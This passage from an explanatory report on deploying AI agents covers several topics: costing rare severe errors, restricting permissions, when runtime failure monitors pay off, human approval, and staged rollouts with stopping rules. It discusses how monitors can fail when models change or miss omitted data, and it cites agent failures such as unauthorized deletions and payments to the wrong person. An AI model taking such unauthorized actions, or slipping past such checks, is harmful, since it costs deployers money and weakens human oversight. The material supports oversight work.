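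A trial of 1,000 tasks would have only a 1% chance of including one of A's disasters, so the company would almost certainly conclude that A is cheaper. Even the corrected average doesn't show how likely a disaster is in a given year. A company with 100,000 tasks a year would have a 63% chance of at least one with A and a 28% chance with B. If losing $200,000 would bankrupt it, neither agent is acceptable in this form, whatever its average cost.

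Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for this reason. Their separate safety score is still an average, because it multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how severe the violations are. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on tau-bench, which an agent could get by committing minor violations in 15% of tasks or the most serious kind in 4%. Few deployers would consider these equally bad, so the number and type of severe violations are more useful than the score.

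### Refusing a use or limiting the scope

If an agent's worst plausible error is unacceptable and nothing outside the agent can prevent it, the deployer should refuse that use. But removing one ability is often enough. An agent without permission to delete records can't cause the $200,000 loss, and the deployer can then compare A and B on their ordinary errors. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while giving it no more authority than an untrusted account. Those rules should be enforced through permissions and checks that the agent can't waive.

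A deployer can also limit which inputs an agent receives. Suppose ordinary code recognizes the 100 unfamiliar tasks, for example by their language or file type, and sends them all to people. A then makes 27 silent errors and causes 100 handovers, which is close to B's 20 and 130. If each handover costs $5, this arrangement is the cheapest when a silent error costs between about $15 and $21. It doesn't rely on the agent's confidence, so it suits agents with poor discrimination, but it works only for kinds of input the deployer has thought of.

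### Which agents need more failure detection

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) recommends that deployers decide how closely to watch an agent while it works based on the stakes of its actions, whether anyone can undo them, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design enables it to do.

| Factor | Less detection needed | More detection needed |
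|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Scheduling, summarizing | Sensitive financial data, health, critical systems |
| Reversibility | Work in a test environment | Payments, deletions, sent messages |
| Affordances | Fixed tools and workflows | Free choice of tools, memory across sessions |

An agent can rank low on one factor and high on another. For example, a scheduling agent has low stakes, but nobody can unsend its invitations. The framework also has no numerical thresholds, so it can help a deployer decide which actions need protection but not how much to spend on protecting them.

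Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with alarms or miss critical failures. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested cheaper monitors on small open models. One learned what normal runs look like from records of an agent's steps. When Dubey set it up for one model and used it on another, it did barely better than chance and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised its discrimination to 0.885. A monitor may therefore stop working when a deployer switches models, which is when it is most needed.

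In the same study, two simple code checks did better than the learned monitor. One recalculated the agent's total from the tool results it had received, and the other confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The learned monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. The tasks suited these checks because each task had a total to recalculate and a known list of calls. Like the monitor in Kaynar and colleagues' study, the recalculation can't detect that a tool left out half the rows.

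Detection is also more valuable when the system can act on it. Dubey's system returned each flagged run to its last step of gathering facts and continued from there. This repaired 45% of the failures, compared with 16% for trying again, and raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%. Such a repair is possible only if the check comes before the agent does something irreversible, such as making a payment or deleting data.

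Srikumar, who also led the Partnership on AI report, points out in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that restrictions work only against failures someone has predicted, while monitoring is meant to catch the rest. The argument is sound, but it is a better case for monitoring outcomes than for monitoring known warning signs, because a list of warning signs also relies on predictions.

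### When to require approval

When an agent needs approval to act, a person checks the action before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues likewise distinguish augmentation, where someone reviews an agent's output first, from automation, where nobody does. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without review.

Whether approval is worth its cost depends on the price of a review and how many errors it catches. Suppose reviewers check only the tasks that the agent completes, each review costs $1, reviewers catch 80% of errors, and fixing each caught error costs $5. Handovers again cost $5. The table compares total costs per 1,000 tasks.

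| Arrangement | Error costs $10 | Error costs $30 | Error costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | $600 | $1,800 | $12,000 |
| A with review | $1,360 | $1,600 | $3,640 |
| B alone | $850 | $1,250 | $4,650 |
| B with review | $1,640 | $1,720 | $2,400 |

Agent A alone is cheapest when an error costs less than $16.25, agent B alone when it costs between $16.25 and about $59, and B with review when it costs more. But only 20 of B's 870 completed results are wrong, and reviewers who approve hundreds of correct results in a row may stop reading carefully. If they catch 40% of errors instead of 80%, review saves money only when an error costs more than about $114.

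A company can often do better by reviewing only some actions. If 50 of the 870 tasks involve deletions or refunds above $100, it can require approval for those and let the rest go through. It should choose which actions to review by the type of action and the amount, which code can read reliably, as well as by the agent's confidence.

### Releasing in stages

Tests before release leave a lot of uncertainty, so a deployer can start by giving the agent a small share of the work and expand it only if the results are good. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that companies require minimum reliability scores before an agent leaves its test environment, much as aviation requires certification. The agent might first need approval for every action, then work alone on 5% of tasks, then 25%, and finally all.

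The company should write down a stopping rule for each stage beforehand, because people are tempted to explain away failures once a launch is under way. Suppose the company wants no more than 2% silent failures and has people check 300 random results at each stage against an independent record. It could stop the launch as soon as the checkers find an eleventh silent failure. An agent with a true rate of 2% would trigger this rule about 4% of the time. Agent A, with a rate of 6%, would trigger it about 97% of the time, usually well before the 300th check.

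Passing doesn't prove that the rate is below 2%, since an agent with a 3% rate would pass about 70% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, the company would have to find no more than one failure in 300. An agent needs a true rate well below 2% to pass that test regularly, so a strict limit requires either a better agent or many more checks.

The company should stop the agent immediately after a single severe failure, such as an unauthorized deletion or a payment to the wrong person, even if the other 299 results are perfect, because waiting to count more would take too long. It should also set a limit for loud failures. For example, it could stop giving the agent new tasks when handovers have to wait more than 15 minutes. If the company changes the agent's model, tools or instructions, it should return the agent to an earlier stage.

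A stopping rule is useful only if the company can follow it. When the agent handles 5% of the 1,000 daily tasks, stopping it returns 50 tasks a day to people who still do that job. When it handles all of them, replacing it would take 28 people at 10 minutes per task, and the four who handle B's handovers could do only 144 tasks a day. If most of the other staff have left by then, the company may keep the agent running despite its failures because it has no other way to get the work done.
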